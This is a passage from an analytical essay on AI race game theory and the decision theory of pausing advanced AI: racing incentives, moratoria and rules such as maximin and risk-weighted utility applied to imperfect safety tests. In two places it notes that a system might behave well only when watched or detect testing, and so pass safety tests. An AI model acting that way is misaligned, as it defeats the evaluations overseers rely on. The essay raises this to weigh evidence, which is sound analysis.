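| Deployment is worthwhile for the player who deploys | 37.5 | 262.5 |
| Deployment is worthwhile for both players together | 62.5 | 512.5 |

If the prize is 30 and a catastrophe means a loss of 100, a player who deploys expects to lose 6, and one who is beaten to it expects to lose 20. Both players therefore race to deploy, even though each expects to end up worse off. With a catastrophe of this size, this happens for prizes from 12.5 to 37.5, a range Tan calls the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens the range.

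Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first strike can expect peace to continue if its rival fears retaliation, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger its reason to refrain. A player who refrains from deploying AI has no such protection if the rival deploys anyway.

### What the cancellation depends on

Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that a player who holds back will lose it. If the rival would also hold back, not deploying means that nobody deploys, which is worth zero. With a prize of 30, both players would prefer this outcome to a race. The size of the catastrophe then matters again, because it determines whether deploying is worth more than zero.

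The catastrophe also cancels out only if both players' systems are equally safe. Tan considers a player who believes its own system is safer than the rival's. With a winner who takes everything, the advantage of moving first becomes

*s*(own) × *V* − *I* + *D* × [*s*(own) − *s*(rival)].

If a player thinks its own system is 80 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's 70 per cent, and it counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100, it will be willing to deploy for any prize, however small. The people who most fear a catastrophe then have the strongest reason to race, provided they trust themselves more than their rivals. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman.

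Under the same formula, a larger catastrophe can also be a deterrent. If the rival's system would be 90 per cent likely to be safe, perhaps because the rival would take longer over it, the prize has to exceed 25 when the loss from a catastrophe is 100, and 137.5 when it is 1,000. Safety improves with research time in Tan's model, but the comparison between moving first and being beaten fixes both systems at the same level of safety, so it leaves out the main benefit a delay is supposed to bring. Tan also leaves it to later work to fully price the option to wait, so the result shows how a race can destroy that option, but not that it always does.

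Tan's proposed remedies change the payoffs. A regulator could make developers deposit money that they forfeit if they deploy a system without a safety certificate. To match the planner's standard, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe to one player, which Tan concedes is impossible for a global disaster. The players could instead agree to share the prize. If a catastrophe costs 100, promising the loser 40 per cent would raise the racing threshold to the planner's 62.5. But if winning brought the dominance Tan describes, it is hard to see who could make the winner share the prize.

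### More competitors and credible commitments

Adding competitors generally makes the race more dangerous. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When a fixed total is spread over more firms, more of it goes into speed, and the probability of catastrophe rises. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, Dziuda argues much as Tan does that a firm that leaves the race will still suffer any catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

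The critical number also affects what a regulator should do about computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make the technology safer, because they spend some of the added resources on safety. Above the critical number, it can make the technology riskier instead. A limit on computing power might therefore help when there are many firms but do harm when there are few.

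Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, unlike Tan, think one firm's restraint could do some good. If a company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. On this view, Anthropic's delay could matter more for its effect on other companies than for the days it adds directly. But a pause has option value for a company because it can resume training whenever it likes, and that freedom makes its commitment less convincing to rivals.

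### Trust and the speed of detection

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined. He replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask what stands in the way.

In one model, two firms advance a technology until each decides to stop. The risk of a disaster that would wipe out both firms' profits depends on the more advanced firm's technology, and it ends once both have stopped. A firm that stops alone still profits from what it has built, but its rival gradually erodes those profits and the risk continues.

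In this model, competition alone does not produce an endless race if each firm can see at once when the other stops and both know that the other is rational. The firms advance the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than the point at which a firm would stop even if its rival had frozen its technology at the current level. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop as well.

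A race can result when firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped. The firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices, so each would rather stop second. If detection is slow enough, both may race forever. If it is fast, they still go past the limit, but on average only by an amount roughly proportional to the detection delay.

Doubts about the rival do more damage. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm may be a type that never stops, whatever its rival does. The outcome then depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other would be willing to stop. In their illustrative case, racing causes a disaster after one period on average. If a stop takes two periods on average to detect, their formulas give three zones:

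- Below about 9 per cent, neither firm ever stops, and disaster is certain.
- Between about 9 and 17 per cent, two willing firms may both stop immediately or may both race for ever, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above about 17 per cent, endless racing by two willing firms is no longer certain in any equilibrium, and it becomes less likely as trust grows. At 50 per cent trust, its probability is at most about 4 per cent.

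These thresholds are low because the chosen numbers make stopping together more than eight times as valuable as racing for ever, so they should not reassure anyone about real companies. The more general finding is that better monitoring can backfire. It makes stopping first safer, since a willing rival will respond sooner, but it also reduces what a firm loses by racing on until the rival has visibly stopped. If each firm thinks the other is only 8 per cent likely to be willing, they can stop together when detection takes three periods, but they always race to disaster when it takes one. When it takes half a period, stopping first becomes worthwhile and endless racing is no longer an equilibrium.

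Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a firm that has stopped can never restart, so their results concern a permanent halt, which leaves no option to exercise later. They don't address how firms that can resume would sustain restraint. Such firms would have less to lose by stopping first, but each would have less reason to trust that the other had really stopped. In Gan's terms, all the danger in their main model is step hazard, because operating the existing technology is safe. If that technology remained dangerous, a joint stop would remove only part of the risk.

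### When a moratorium serves each state's own interest

If holding back can make a catastrophe less likely, the size of the catastrophe affects whether a state should race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses this to answer the objection that no state would keep to a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a winner that paused has no chance of causing one. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, and the loser then receives less than 1, falling to 0 if the winner takes everything.

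A state prefers to pause only if a catastrophe would be bad enough, and how bad depends on what its rival does. The table gives the thresholds for two evenly matched states, calculated from the model's formulas. The harm from a catastrophe is expressed as a multiple of the value of a safe victory.

| Conditions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, little uncertainty about the technology | Above 1.6 | Above 8.9 |
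| Winner takes everything, more uncertainty | Above 0.8 | Above 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the value, little uncertainty | Above 0.8 | Above 5.9 |

In the top row, if both states regard a catastrophe as five times as bad as a safe victory is good, each wants to pause as long as the other does, so a moratorium that serves both is stable. A race is also stable, because neither wants to pause alone. If both regard a catastrophe as less than 1.6 times as bad, they race. If they regard it as more than 8.9 times as bad, each should pause whatever its rival does, because a cautious state might still win and would then prevent the catastrophe.

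Most people would put human extinction well above 1.6 on this scale, so the model makes a mutual moratorium look attainable if leaders believe the risk is 15 per cent. Their beliefs matter more here than the true risk. The paper cites expert statements, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as evidence that concern is rising. These show growing attention, but they are much weaker evidence of what American or Chinese leaders would sacrifice. The paper acknowledges that competition still dominates.

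A wide gap between the states makes a unilateral pause more attractive to the leader without bringing about a moratorium. Suppose the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both make the same choice, and the other conditions are those in the top row. If its rival pauses, the leader will pause too, however mild the catastrophe, and it will pause alone if the cost exceeds about 1.4. The follower will join a pause only if the cost exceeds 3.6. At a cost of 3, the leader should therefore pause and the follower should race, hoping to overtake it.

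The model also makes favourable assumptions about pausing. A state that pauses can still win the race, and its superintelligence is then certain to be safe. Pausing in the model is therefore closer to a slow, completely successful safety programme than to a prohibition. The case for pausing would be weaker if the programme left some risk or produced no progress. The states also choose only once, whereas real governments could join a moratorium and abandon it later.

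A race model from RAND, an American research organisation, also allows for stable cooperation when, according to Tan, the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. RAND nevertheless concludes that incentives will continue to favour acceleration. The two sides disagree more about how much danger leaders see, and whether rivals would believe each other's promises to stop, than about the logic.

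Even states willing to delay would need a way to check that others were doing the same. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that society may need "the option to buy time" but lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Governments would therefore still have to create the option for the industry as a whole to wait.

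Amodei and Lifland disagree about how to use America's present lead. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be allowed to build advanced AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing.

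The AI Futures Project estimates the lead at four to eight months, which may be enough time for a short negotiation. If the negotiation failed, those months would not be entirely wasted, because safety research could continue during the talks. But they could no longer be used for a delay just before the launch of a superintelligence, when Bostrom expects the extra time to be most valuable.

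## Whether the asymmetry settles comparisons of worst cases

Even if rivals cooperate, a pause can end in catastrophe, because the evidence that persuades people to lift it may be wrong. Quasi-option value counts such a catastrophe only in proportion to its probability. Many people who favour a pause compare worst cases instead, and would rather risk the mistake that humanity would survive. The result of that comparison depends on the decision rule used.

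### Three plans and a perfect test

Suppose the project in the report's first numerical example is a new AI system that a regulator considers 60 per cent likely to be safe. Deploying it now yields 12 if it is safe and −10 if it is dangerous. The regulator could instead wait, giving up the initial benefit of 2, and deploy the system only if it passes a safety test. Never deploying it yields 0.

If the test is perfect, waiting yields 10 with a safe system and 0 with a dangerous one. Its worst case is 0, the same as never deploying, so maximin permits either plan. Waiting is the obvious choice, since it is never worse and may be much better.

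Minimax regret also favours waiting. If the system is safe, deploying now is best, so waiting falls short by 2 and never deploying by 12. If the system is dangerous, deploying now falls short by 10 and the other two plans do not fall short. The largest regrets are therefore 10 for deploying now, 2 for waiting and 12 for never deploying.

Risk-weighted expected utility starts from a plan's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it. An ordinary expected value would multiply each improvement by the probability *p* of doing at least that well. Buchak's rule multiplies it by a function *r*(*p*) instead. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, use *r*(*p*) = *p*² as their main example. With that function, deploying now is worth

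−10 + 0.6² × 22 = −2.08,

compared with 3.2 in expected value. Waiting for the perfect test is worth 0.6² × 10 = 3.6, and never deploying is worth 0. All four rules therefore accept waiting, and only maximin is indifferent between waiting and abstaining.

### A test that misses some dangerous systems

Now suppose that safe systems always pass the test, but a quarter of dangerous ones pass too. There are three possible states.

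| Plan | Safe (0.6) | Dangerous, test catches it (0.3) | Dangerous, test misses it (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 12 | −10 | −10 |
| Wait, then deploy if the system passes | 10 | 0 | −12 |
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting has an expected value of 6 − 0.1 × 12 = 4.8, still better than the 3.2 from deploying immediately. But its worst case is now −12, worse than the −10 from immediate deployment, because a regulator who waits and then releases a dangerous system suffers the same harm without having collected the initial 2.

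| Plan | Expected value | Worst case | Largest regret | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 3.2 | −10 | 10 | −2.08 |
| Wait for a perfect test | 6 | 0 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Wait for a test that misses a quarter | 4.8 | −12 | 12 | 1.32 |
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

With the imperfect test, expected value and risk-weighted utility still favour waiting, but maximin favours never deploying and minimax regret favours deploying now.

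A plan's worst case includes whatever happens after the pause ends, so the power to lift a pause does not improve the worst case if people might lift it by mistake. Reversibility protects the worst case only if the evidence is conclusive or the plan ends with never building advanced AI. Someone who argues for a temporary pause on maximin grounds has therefore argued for a permanent ban, unless they expect a perfect test.

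A regulator who used maximin would abstain whatever the test showed. Even if the system passed, deploying it could still yield −12, while abstaining would yield 0. Since the test could not change the decision, the quasi-option value of waiting for it would be zero.

Minimax regret leads to odder behaviour. At the outset, it favours deploying an untested system. Suppose the regulator waits anyway, the system passes, and the regulator recalculates the regrets. The maximum regret is now 12 for deploying and 10 for abstaining, so the regulator should refuse to deploy. The recommendation changes because the initial benefit of 2 from deploying at once is no longer available after the test.

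The next table shows how each rule's recommendation changes with the quality of the test.

| Dangerous systems the test misses | Expected value | Risk-weighted utility | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wait | Wait | Wait or never deploy | Wait |
| One in a million | Wait | Wait | Never deploy | Deploy now |
| 25% | Wait | Wait | Never deploy | Deploy now |
| 50% | Wait | Never deploy | Never deploy | Deploy now |
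| 75% | Deploy now | Never deploy | Never deploy | Deploy now |

Maximin and minimax regret treat a test that misses one dangerous system in a million the same as one that misses three quarters of them. That is hard to accept as a guide to policy, because developers can improve a safety test but can't make it infallible. The other two rules take the test's quality into account, but they lead to different decisions when it is poor. A regulator who maximises expected value deploys without waiting if the test misses more than about 58 per cent of dangerous systems. The risk-weighted regulator abandons the system if the test misses more than about 41 per cent.

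The size of the catastrophe matters too. If releasing a dangerous system after the test caused a loss of 1,000 instead of 12, waiting and then deploying would have a higher expected value than never deploying only if the test missed fewer than 1.5 per cent of dangerous systems. With the risk-weighted rule, the limit would be about 0.45 per cent. So a person can refuse to deploy a system that might kill everyone without adopting maximin. Expected value is enough to justify refusing if the harm is large and the tests are weak, although a better test could then change the answer, which it could not do under maximin.

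### How much the regulator knows

Waiting was not the best choice under minimax regret because the calculation treated a missed warning as a separate state and left out its probability. When statisticians who use these rules know a test's error rate, they usually average over its errors and apply the rule only to what remains unknown. If the system is dangerous, waiting then yields an average of 0.25 × −12 = −3. The largest regret from waiting falls from 12 to 3, compared with 10 for deploying now and 12 for never deploying, so waiting is again the best choice under minimax regret. It remains so until the test misses more than five sixths of dangerous systems. Never deploying is still the best choice under maximin, because −3 is worse than 0.

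This more lenient calculation suits a test with a known track record, such as a screen for a familiar software flaw. It suits superintelligence badly because the regulator doesn't know the test's error rate. Nobody has a sample of dangerous superintelligences on which to measure how many a test would miss, and a system that behaved well only because it was being watched might pass every time.

Uncertainty about the probability of danger can also be partial. Suppose the regulator trusts the 25 per cent miss rate but knows only that the chance of a dangerous system lies between 10 and 50 per cent. One rule, called gamma-maximin, is to choose the plan whose lowest expected value across that range is highest. Here the lowest values occur at 50 per cent: 1 for deploying now, 3.5 for waiting and 0 for never deploying.

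The choice then depends on the highest probability of danger that the regulator finds credible. The regulator should deploy now if that probability is below about 22 per cent, never deploy if it is above about 77 per cent, and wait if it is in between. Much of the disagreement over worst cases in AI could therefore be restated as a disagreement about the highest credible probability of danger, which people can debate using evidence.

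Koh and Sanguanmoo's guarantee for adaptive speed limits does not help here, because it does not cover the worst harm that AI could do.

### When abstaining has a worst case of its own

Never deploying is so attractive under maximin because we have so far assumed that it is perfectly safe. That assumption is probably false, since people who forgo advanced AI remain exposed to every catastrophe it might have prevented.

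Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of some other disaster after the waiting period. It would cause a loss of 20 if no system had been deployed, but any deployed system, even a dangerous one, would prevent it. Never deploying then has a worst case of −20. Waiting has the same worst case, because the test might lead the regulator to reject a system that would have prevented the disaster.

| Rule | If abstaining is safe | If abstaining carries a 1% chance of −20 |
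|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Wait (4.8) | Wait (4.74) |
| Risk-weighted utility | Wait (1.32) | Wait (1.21) |
| Maximin | Never deploy (0) | Deploy now (−10) |
| Minimax regret | Deploy now (10) | Deploy now (10) |

The figures in brackets show the value of the chosen plan under each rule, except in the last row, where they show its largest regret. The added danger barely affects the results under expected value and risk-weighted utility. Maximin switches directly from a permanent ban to immediate deployment, never selecting a pause.

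Under maximin, the best choice changes from never deploying to deploying now once the worst outcome of abstaining is worse than −10. The probability of that outcome makes no difference, so a one-in-a-billion chance has the same effect as a 1 per cent chance. Anyone who can describe a sufficiently terrible consequence of not building AI can therefore reverse the verdict.

Such consequences are easy to find. Bostrom's example is that everyone now alive eventually dies. The players in Tan's game fear being beaten by a rival whose system is just as dangerous as their own, and Barnett fears that a very long pause would require a global police state. Engineered pandemics are another candidate. In the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the economist and Australian minister Andrew Leigh cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates that unaligned AI has about a 10 per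 cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the coming century, and engineered pandemics about a 3 per cent chance. AI might help prevent such a pandemic, though Leigh also describes ways it could help someone cause one.

If extinction is possible whether or not anyone deploys advanced AI, the worst cases are equal and maximin can't decide between the plans. Choosing between them requires comparing how likely extinction is under each. That comparison may well favor delay, since AI is the larger danger by Ord's estimates and a pause of a few years exposes people to only a small part of a century's risk from pandemics. But the irreversibility of extinction can't settle the comparison, because extinction by a virus is irreversible too.

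A defender of maximin could reasonably reply that only realistic threats should count, which excludes a one-in-a-billion disaster. But the rule then needs a probability threshold below which catastrophes don't count, so a slight change in an uncertain estimate can turn a ban into a recommendation to deploy at once.

### When free information is unwelcome

The case for waiting assumes that more information is worth having. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this is true for someone who maximises expected utility, provided the evidence costs nothing and they will interpret it rationally. Looking at the evidence before choosing is then at least as good in expectation as choosing without it, and strictly better if it might change the choice. The proof uses the same reasoning that showed quasi-option value cannot be negative.

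Good's theorem assumes that information is free, which rules out any loss from delay. It therefore shows only that a regulator who is waiting anyway should look at the test result, not that the regulator should wait. Even this limited conclusion can fail under decision rules that give extra weight to bad outcomes.

Campbell-Moore and Salow illustrate the failure with a lottery of 100 tickets. One option pays $1,000 whatever the ticket. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11 and $1,000 on the rest. An agent with *r*(*p*) = *p*², who values money in proportion to its amount, values the gamble at $990 and so takes the sure $1,000. Someone now offers to tell the agent, for free, whether its ticket is among the first eleven. If it is, the gamble is worth about $1,653, so the agent will switch to it. If it isn't, both options pay $1,000. Accepting the information therefore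 amounts to choosing the gamble, which the agent currently thinks is worse, so the agent refuses it.

The AI example contains a similar case. Suppose the test misses half of all dangerous systems, and the same risk-weighted regulator may run it at no further cost. A system that passed would be 75 per cent likely to be safe. Deploying it would then be worth

−12 + 0.75² × 22 = 0.375,

so the regulator would go ahead. But seen from before the test, the plan of deploying after a pass is worth

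−12 + 0.8² × 12 + 0.6² × 10 = −0.72,

which is worse than never deploying. The regulator can foresee being persuaded by a pass, and so would rather not run the test. A regulator who maximised expected value would run it and consider the plan worth 3.6.

Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, accepts that it can be rational to decline evidence and explains why. Evidence may mislead a person into an act that turns out worse than the one they would otherwise have chosen. The chance of being led to a better act always makes up for this risk for an expected-utility maximiser, but it may not for somebody who gives bad outcomes extra weight. In the example, the misleading result is a pass for a dangerous system, which has a 20 per cent chance of occurring.

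The regulator refuses only tests of middling quality. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the regulator welcomes a test that misses fewer than about 41 per cent of dangerous systems. A test that misses more than about 53 per cent would never persuade the regulator to deploy, so running it would make no difference. Between those figures, the test could persuade the regulator to deploy but is too unreliable for the regulator to want to be persuaded by it, so the regulator refuses it. Risk aversion of this kind therefore doesn't destroy the value of learning about AI, but an advocate of delay who relies on it has to check that the expected evidence is good enough.

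Committing in advance would also solve the problem. The case for refusing the test depends on people choosing whatever seems best at each stage and planning with that in mind, which philosophers call sophisticated choice. A resolute chooser sticks to the plan that looked best at the start, and so could resolve to ignore a pass before running the test. Free evidence then does no harm, though Campbell-Moore and Salow remark that this rescues the principle somewhat trivially. A government might find it hard to keep such a resolution once a profitable system had passed its safety test.

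Changing the formula for *r* would not remove the difficulty. Peter Wakker showed in 1988 that, when people choose in the sophisticated way, it affects every theory that violates the sure-thing principle, which holds that an outcome two options share should not affect the choice between them. Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs have both argued that only expected-utility maximisers are rational, and Briggs adds that agents who follow Buchak's rule lose a valuable tool for simplifying their decisions. Buchak replies in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that these arguments fail. The dispute is unresolved, so a case for pausing AI that depends on Buchak's rule will not persuade everyone who accepts its factual claims.

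### Changing one's mind whatever the news

Gamma-maximin has a more serious problem with information, although it handled a range of probabilities sensibly above. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) describes two urns of ten marbles each. Ten of the marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin selects an urn, and somebody draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 or loses 1.

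However the marbles are divided, the chance of black is one half, so the bet is worth 1 and the agent should take it. Now suppose the agent learns which urn the coin selected. That urn might contain anything from no black marbles to ten, so the probability of black could be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the lowest expected value of the bet is −1. The agent therefore declines the bet and gets 0, whichever urn the coin selected. An agent who foresees this will pay any sum below 1 to avoid learning which urn it was.

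Philosophers call this widening of the range "dilation". It makes the agent dynamically inconsistent. Beforehand, the agent thinks the best plan is to bet whichever urn comes up, but afterwards is certain to abandon that plan, despite learning nothing that favours white over black.

A regulator could be in the same position. Suppose a system was built by one of two training methods, each equally likely, and is 60 per cent likely to be safe overall. One method may be much safer than the other, but nobody knows which, so the chance of safety under either method might be anywhere from 20 to 100 per cent. If the only choice is between deploying now and never, deploying is worth 3.2 before the regulator learns which method was used. Once the regulator learns this, the lowest expected value of deploying is −5.6 whichever method it was, so a regulator who follows gamma-maximin refuses to deploy.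 That regulator would give up anything less than 3.2 to avoid learning the method.

A well-understood safety test would not have this effect, because passing it raises the probability of safety by a known amount. But much of the evidence about AI is harder to interpret. If researchers find that a model can detect when it is being tested, its good behaviour in tests becomes weaker evidence of safety, by an unknown amount. A pause that produced many such findings could leave a cautious regulator with a wider range of credible probabilities than before. The regulator would then find it harder to lift the pause, even if the findings were, on balance, neither good nor bad news.

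Bradley and Steele think it is irrational to have to pay to avoid free evidence, and they count this against gamma-maximin. They prefer a more permissive rule that excludes an option only if some other option is better on every probability in the range. This rule sometimes allows people to avoid free evidence but never requires it. However, it often gives no guidance. If the probability of danger could be anywhere from 10 to 50 per cent, deploying now is better than waiting at 10 per cent and worse at 50 per cent, so the rule permits both and excludes only never deploying.

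### Sunstein's two precautionary principles

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposes two principles for regulators facing irreversible or extreme harms. Under the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who lack information about how large or likely an irreversible harm is should buy an "option" to prevent it later, giving something up now to keep that choice open. The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for special precautions against worst-case scenarios when the outcome could be catastrophic.

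The irreversible-harm principle applies ordinary option theory to regulation. For AI, the option might be a pause, or equipment for monitoring chips that would make a later pause possible. Regulators need the probability and size of the harm to calculate what the option is worth, but the principle is meant for cases where they know neither. It supports looking for ways to keep the choice open that sacrifice little, but it can't settle whether a pause is worth losing trillions of dollars or millions of lives.

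Sunstein's later essay on irreversible environmental harm adds that the word "irreversible" is ambiguous, since every loss is in a sense irreversible because time runs in one direction. Economists use the word for a loss of flexibility, but people may also call a harm irreversible because it destroys something distinctive that nothing could replace. Extinction is irreversible in both senses. The second sense gives people a reason to avoid extinction even if they will never learn anything more, so it could support a permanent ban, which quasi-option value could not. But it gives no reason to think that waiting will make deployment safer, and it applies equally to extinction from other causes.

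Sunstein bases the catastrophic-harm principle on two claims. People tend to underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe, and regulators sometimes face uncertainty in the strict sense, where nobody can assign probabilities. The first claim is a reason to do the ordinary expected-loss calculation properly, so only the second might justify a different rule, such as maximin.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) criticises a stronger version of precaution, which requires regulators to act against any potential risk, even without proof that significant harm is likely. Taken seriously, he argues, this requirement is "literally paralyzing", because regulation and inaction both create risks and it forbids both. A pause on AI, for example, could prolong deaths from disease. The objection is strong against a principle that covers the dangers on only one side, but weaker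 against the catastrophic-harm principle, since a regulator can compare the catastrophes on either side and may find that one is much larger.

On maximin itself, Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, concludes that it is generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" because it is likely to reduce wellbeing. He finds it attractive in four situations:

- The worst cases are very bad and fairly likely.
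- They are unlikely but so bad that preventing them is worthwhile anyway.
- The distribution has "fat tails", so that extreme outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones.
- Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

In the first two situations, and often in the third, a regulator who maximised expected value would reach the same decision as one who used maximin. Only the last situation requires maximin. Even there, a government that tried to eliminate every catastrophe of unknown probability could spend its whole budget on the first few and have nothing left for dangers it knew to be likely.

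Leigh's lecture falls between the two approaches. He accepts that the probability of human extinction is uncertain in the strict sense, which makes expected value harder to apply, but argues that economists would lose a disciplined way to weigh the stakes if they abandoned cost-benefit analysis. Because extinction leaves "no chance to learn from failure and try again", he treats uncertainty as a reason to give more weight to prevention. He does not specify how much more, and the rules in this section differ on that point.

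### When maximin is reasonable

The best-known defence of maximin covers fewer cases than people often apply the rule to. John Rawls, who relied on maximin in his theory of justice, thought it suited only unusual situations in which the chooser has no reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little for anything above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could lead to outcomes that nobody could accept. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner later used these conditions to defend a limited precautionary principle, adding that the threat must be realistic.

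Advanced AI meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes, at least for anyone who considers extinction a realistic threat. It only partly meets the one about probabilities. Researchers' estimates of the risk range from zero to well above 10 per cent, and there is no long record to test them against, but regulators have some information and may be able to narrow the range as systems develop.

The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. If advanced AI could cure most diseases and greatly lengthen lives, few people would say they cared little about missing those benefits. Someone who expects ordinary medicine to deliver most of them eventually, or who thinks present life is good enough, could come closer to accepting the condition.

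Rawls's condition also presupposes that the cautious option guarantees an acceptable minimum. A permanent ban does not guarantee one if people remain exposed to pandemics, war and a rival's secret project. A short pause comes closer to meeting the condition about gains, because it postpones the benefits of AI without giving them up. But someone must decide whether to deploy when the pause ends, and unless the evidence is conclusive by then, deployment could still lead to the worst case that the pause was meant to avoid.
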